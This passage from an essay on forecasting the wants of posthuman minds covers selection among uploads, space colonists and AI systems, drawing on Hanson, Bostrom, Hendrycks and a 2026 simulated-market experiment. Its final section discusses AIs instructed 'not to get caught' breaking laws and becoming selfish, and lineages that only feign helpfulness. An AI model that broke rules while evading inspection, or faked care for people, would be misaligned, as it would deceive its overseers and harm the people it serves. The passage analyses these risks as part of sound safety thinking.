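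She also imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say they love it and would never go back. You can't find out what it is like without being bitten. You also can't simply take your friends' word for it, because the bite may have changed what they value, and they might be happy now even though their old selves would have hated what they became.

This is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to be bitten, but a smaller one for someone predicting what she will want afterwards. If 95 of your 100 friends craved blood after the bite, you probably will too, even if you can't imagine the craving. Evidence about other people can replace imagination, which is how most of us know that new parents will probably love their children. This method won't work for the first superintelligence that grows out of a human mind, because there are no earlier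 cases.

Vinge expected this kind of growth even in the kindest future he could imagine. He thought that a mind that stayed the same size could not live forever, since after a few thousand years it would seem more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". It would have to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with the soul it had been at first. He thought the later mind would include everything the original was, but would also be vastly more.

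An adult may remember badly wanting a particular toy at age six, and even feel tender about it, without going out to buy the toy. Similarly, a mind that grew from a human one could remember every human want it once had and act on none of them. The original human's wants would still be evidence about what the mind wanted in the first stages of growth, when it was a little cleverer and otherwise much the same.

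A mind that could edit itself might change in less natural ways. Yudkowsky suggested in 2002 that someone could connect the pleasure people take in food to solving puzzles instead. To predict what a person with this power would enjoy, we have to know what she enjoys now, what she wants to enjoy, and whether she would still want that after the first few edits. Yudkowsky called his own assumption that people would keep part of their human mental design "rather shaky".

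### How well people predict changes in their values

Forecasts of future wants can be tested on a small scale in ordinary life, because people's values change somewhat over ten years even without enhancement. In "The End of History Illusion" (*Science*, 2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied whether people expect this change. Their studies included more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, many of them recruited through a television programme's website.

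For the study of values, people rated how important things such as security, success and pleasure were to them. Some then gave the ratings they thought they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later. The psychologists compared predicted and remembered change over the same decade of life, such as the change 30-year-olds predicted and the change 40-year-olds remembered. The younger group consistently predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained even among people over 50. The pattern was similar for personality and everyday preferences.

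The illusion also affected how much people said they would pay for concerts. The average was $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

People may remember more change than there was, which could also explain the difference between predicted and remembered change. For personality, the psychologists compared the memories with a survey that had tested the same Americans about ten years apart, and found roughly similar amounts of change. They had no such check for values. Comparing 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds also mixes the effects of age with differences between generations.

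The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection soon after the paper appeared. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and believes that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 3 or 5. Asked for her best guess, she will sensibly answer 4. The calculation then counts her as predicting no change, although she is certain her rating will change by one point. Her answer reflects uncertainty about the direction of the change, which is not an illusion. The objection does not apply when researchers ask people *how much* they expect to change.

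If the illusion is real, people who imagine their own distant future will tend to overestimate how many of their present values they will keep. A forecaster can correct for this by expecting more change than those people predict, but the study does not show which values will replace the old ones. It also covers only ten years of normal adult life, during which people's brains stay about equally capable.

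## Forecasting wants from competition and survival

A forecaster can ask which wants will be common after many generations of competition, even without knowing how any one mind's wants will change. If some wants lead minds to make more copies of themselves, or to gather more wealth for making copies, those wants will spread even if nobody chooses them. In the discussion with colleagues, Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning about selection might be one of the simple conclusions people could correctly draw about posthuman minds. Like the butterfly's instinct to flee, this reasoning does not depend on understanding what those minds think.

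### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that 1% of a population has a want that makes it grow by 3% per period, while everyone else grows by 2%. The odds that a randomly chosen member has the want are 1 to 99 at first, and they change as follows:

odds after t periods = (1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^t

Half the population has the want once the odds are even, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 470 periods. After another 470 periods, 99% of the population has it.

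Starting out rare delays this surprisingly little. A want held at first by one member in a million would need about 1,400 periods to spread to half. The size of the advantage matters more. If the growth rates were 2.1% and 2%, a want that started at the original 1% would need about 4,700 periods to reach half.

The forecast also depends on how long a period lasts. If a period is a human generation of 25 years, 470 periods would take nearly 12,000 years, and values would change for many other reasons in that time. If minds could copy themselves every week, 470 periods would take nine years.

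### Uploads that copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that copying minds would make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. He assumed that engineers would learn to copy a brain into a computer, creating an "upload", before they understood it well enough to design a mind, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. People have children too slowly for selection to keep up with a changing world, but a copy of an upload could start work at once and would inherit the original's values far more reliably than a child does.

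He gave the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload and does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers a loan to buy a new brain and body for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still find life worth living, and she keeps accepting such offers until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest income she would accept. Lawyers who insist on more lose their jobs, and copies of her soon make up a large share of all contract lawyers. The profession comes to accept lower pay because lawyers willing to take it have replaced the others, not because anyone was persuaded.

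Hanson therefore expected most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short. Lenders would speed up this shift by looking for people whose values made them likely to repay. But he did not think uploads would come to want as many copies as possible. Those who copied themselves just because they liked having copies around would become numerous for a while and then fall behind. Those who were too reluctant to copy themselves would also fall behind. Over many generations, selection would favour the values that brought a lineage the best long-term return on its investments, including its investments in leisure, so uploads would give up only the comforts that cost more than they brought in.

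Hanson also predicted that attitudes to death would change. Suppose a copy costs 1 unit of wealth and has a 10% chance of earning 20, but otherwise runs out of money and loses its body. A lineage that spends 100 units on a hundred such copies can expect to earn about 200, though about ninety of the copies will fail. An upload who regarded each failure as a death might refuse to make them. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who thought such a failure was not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

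Selection would still work against risks that hit the whole lineage at once. If a lineage's entire wealth were equally likely to double or to fall to 40% of its value in each period, it would gain 20% per period on average. But one good period and one bad one would leave it with 2 × 0.4, or 80%, of what it had, so most lineages that kept taking this bet would dwindle. Hanson suggested that the surviving values would be roughly logarithmic for repeated risks of this kind, meaning that halving one's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good.

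This forecast is fairly specific because selection would start from human values, which people know well. Hanson stopped it at the point where engineers could substantially modify minds or build human-level AI at a competitive cost, and he found it particularly hard to forecast beyond that.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) works out a similar scenario at much greater length, calling the uploads "ems", short for emulations. Most ems would be copies of no more than about a thousand very productive people, and they would work hard for wages near subsistence. Many would be short-lived copies made for a single task, and would not much mind ending when it was done. Hanson also thought ems might return to some attitudes of farming societies, such as greater religiosity, because they too would be poor. That guess relies on a theory about human history as well as on selection, so it is less secure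 than the forecast about work.

### The race for empty stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied the same reasoning to space settlement. He supposed that colonists send "seeds" to distant stars, and that each seed grows into a colony that launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever arrives first gets it. Eventually, the colonists at the frontier will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

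A colony at the frontier may launch an enormous number of seeds, but on average only one survives to settle another star. If colonists there could still increase in number from one generation to the next, some of them could accept slower growth in return for more speed, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until the colonists at the frontier had no growth left to give up.

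Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to tougher seeds. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey, a seed that can penetrate twice as much dust and radiation has about a one in a million chance, the square root of one in a trillion.

Hanson concluded that frontier colonists would mainly value whatever kept them at the frontier. Descendants who fell behind but kept these values would hurry to catch up and have little interest in building lasting civilisations. On the Extropians list, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

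In 1984 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, whom Hanson quotes, had used natural selection to predict almost the opposite. He argued that civilisations which could not stop growing would perish when they reached the limits of their own star system, so the galaxy would fill up with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Hanson thought instead that slow civilisations would be left with nothing to settle. His argument is stronger if interstellar travel is practical, because a few civilisations that managed to expand could outnumber all those that stayed at home.

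### What the method needs

A forecast of this kind depends on five conditions:

- Minds differ in what they want. Selection cannot spread a want that nobody has. When a member of the list suggested that mutations would produce colonists who settled down behind the frontier, Hanson found this plausible but did not know how much mutation there would be.
- Copies keep their originals' wants. Suppose that 1% of the faster-growing lineage loses its special want in each period. The lineage then grows by a factor of 1.03 × 0.99, or 1.0197, which is less than its rivals' 1.02, so the want never takes over.
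- The wants affect growth. A preference for blue over green probably makes no difference to how fast a lineage grows, so the method cannot predict which colour will be popular.
- Competition continues. If the winners of an early round can end it, they may keep whatever wants they had at the time.
- There are enough generations. *Space races* objects that Hanson's colonists make many short journeys, while colonists who travelled very long distances would have few generations. If they crossed a billion light-years in steps of ten million, they would have only a hundred. A want with the one-point advantage of the earlier example would rise from 1% to about 2.6%.

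If these conditions hold, a mind cannot escape the pressure by living forever. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, approvingly quoted Moravec's remark that long-run survival "requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep raising the standard. A mind that refused to change might be content for a long time while its share of the world's resources shrank.

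### A single power or an agreement

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom treated this kind of selection as a danger. He imagined uploads replacing parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the work more efficiently, until no conscious beings are left. He also imagined play, art and love disappearing because they no longer help anyone compete. He argued that people could reliably prevent such outcomes only by forming a *singleton*, a single top-level decision-maker that no rival could challenge. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

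A singleton does not have to want what would win a competition, because it has no competitors. To predict what it wants, a forecaster has to go back to asking who made it and how. It would still have to prevent competition among its own parts, which could be difficult if some of them were at distant stars and its orders took years to arrive.

Weaker agreements could also limit selection. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, because biologists can use selection to predict behaviour only where creatures compete without much coordination. In his 1994 article, he had already mentioned that a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers to keep its wages up, and that governments might tax copying.

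Such an agreement has to cover almost everyone, because even a single upload outside it could start a lineage that eventually outgrew all the others. Hanson thought that without a world government or strong treaties, some country would eventually develop uploads even if most others banned them.

### When every lineage expands alike

Selection can also leave final goals undetermined. Suppose one lineage wants only to have as many descendants as possible, and another wants to fill the universe with music. If the music lovers are patient, they will expand as fast as they can and build concert halls later, because stopping to build one at every star would make them fall behind. Both lineages will then grow at the same rate, so if the music lovers start with 1% of the population, they will keep 1% however long the competition lasts.

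Carrying a distant goal would barely slow colonists down. The music lovers' seeds would need some extra instructions for what to do when the race was over. If their weight slowed the seeds by one part in a trillion, the seeds would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, a delay of about four days. Accidents along the way would matter far more. Because the universe is expanding, colonists can reach only a limited number of galaxies, so such a small handicap would not have time to add up. Computers could also compare copies of the instructions and correct errors, which would protect the goal from mutation.

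Hanson's model allows for such colonists because they can behave differently at different places and times. At the frontier, nobody could tell the music lovers from colonists who loved speed for its own sake. The two groups would act differently only after falling too far behind to catch up, when the speed lovers would keep chasing the frontier and the music lovers would start building.

The strategy does require a lineage to postpone what it wants for a very long time and to recognise when it can safely stop competing. If rivals kept attacking, it might have to use all its resources for defence. People are also bad at waiting. Someone who works hard only to rest later may give up sooner than someone who loves the work, so selection among early uploads might well change their final goals. Selection would change the final goals of machines much less if they planned perfectly and sought resources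 whatever those goals were.

### Competition among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition between companies and between armed forces would have a similar effect on AI. Developers would build many different systems and copy the successful ones. He imagined one company telling its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible company told its AI not to get caught. The second AI would have more options, so it would generally do better, and other companies would copy it. Hendrycks expected the most influential AIs to become selfish in this way even if some developers built altruistic ones. A generation of AIs might last only minutes, so there would be plenty of time for selection to work.

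More options are an advantage only if using them is profitable. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $10,000 each time, but inspectors catch one violation in twenty and fine the company $300,000. The average fine per violation is $15,000, so an AI that never breaks the rule does better. Hendrycks himself proposed regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation as ways to counter selection.

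Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), in "The Selfish Machine?", objected that selection by people is more like the domestication of animals. Breeders chose docile dogs, and customers may likewise choose obedient AI. They agreed that AI could become very dangerous if it reproduced without human supervision. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly argues that users' demands have so far determined which AI traits are selected, and that selection has not shaped AI to survive and reproduce. This describes present systems well. But a system that pleases customers may not want what is good for them, and people would no longer control selection if machines chose which machines to copy.

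Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, observed selection directly in markets of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. New agents, given altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions, replaced those that went bankrupt. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and the other charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

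| Market | Correct answers at the start | After 25 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for each token | 37% | 10% |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% |

In the second market an average agent at first earned 100 units per question and paid about 309, so it would have gone bankrupt within five rounds. Agents that wrote less lasted longer but got more answers wrong, because the model needs to write out its working to do hard sums. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, and the agents could not have been scheming to exploit the payment rule, because they did not know it and got no feedback. A forecaster who looked only at the rule would have predicted short answers and might have missed the errors.

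The rise to 67% without selection was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions may improve them by itself, so selection may not explain all of the rise to 94%. The experiment shows that the agents' behaviour changed, but it gives no reason to think that their final goals did. The underlying model was the same in every round.

More theoretical work compares kinds of behaviour by the long-run growth of the populations that follow them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that have to balance finishing a task against behaving properly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when competition would preserve behaviour that benefits people but slows an AI lineage's growth. People can offset the slower growth by giving resources to the systems whose behaviour they favour, or by restoring them after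 failures. But if people do not direct this help accurately enough, selection favours systems that do nothing for them.

Whether helpfulness spreads can depend on how accurately people judge it. Suppose that helping people reduces a lineage's growth by one percentage point, and that people add five points to the growth of any lineage they judge helpful. If they judge correctly 60% of the time, they add an average of three points to helpful lineages and two to unhelpful ones. The one-point difference only offsets the growth lost by helping, so helpfulness spreads only if people judge correctly more than 60% of the time. Even then, a lineage that helped people only to get more electricity would spread as fast as one that cared about them, if both behaved the same way.
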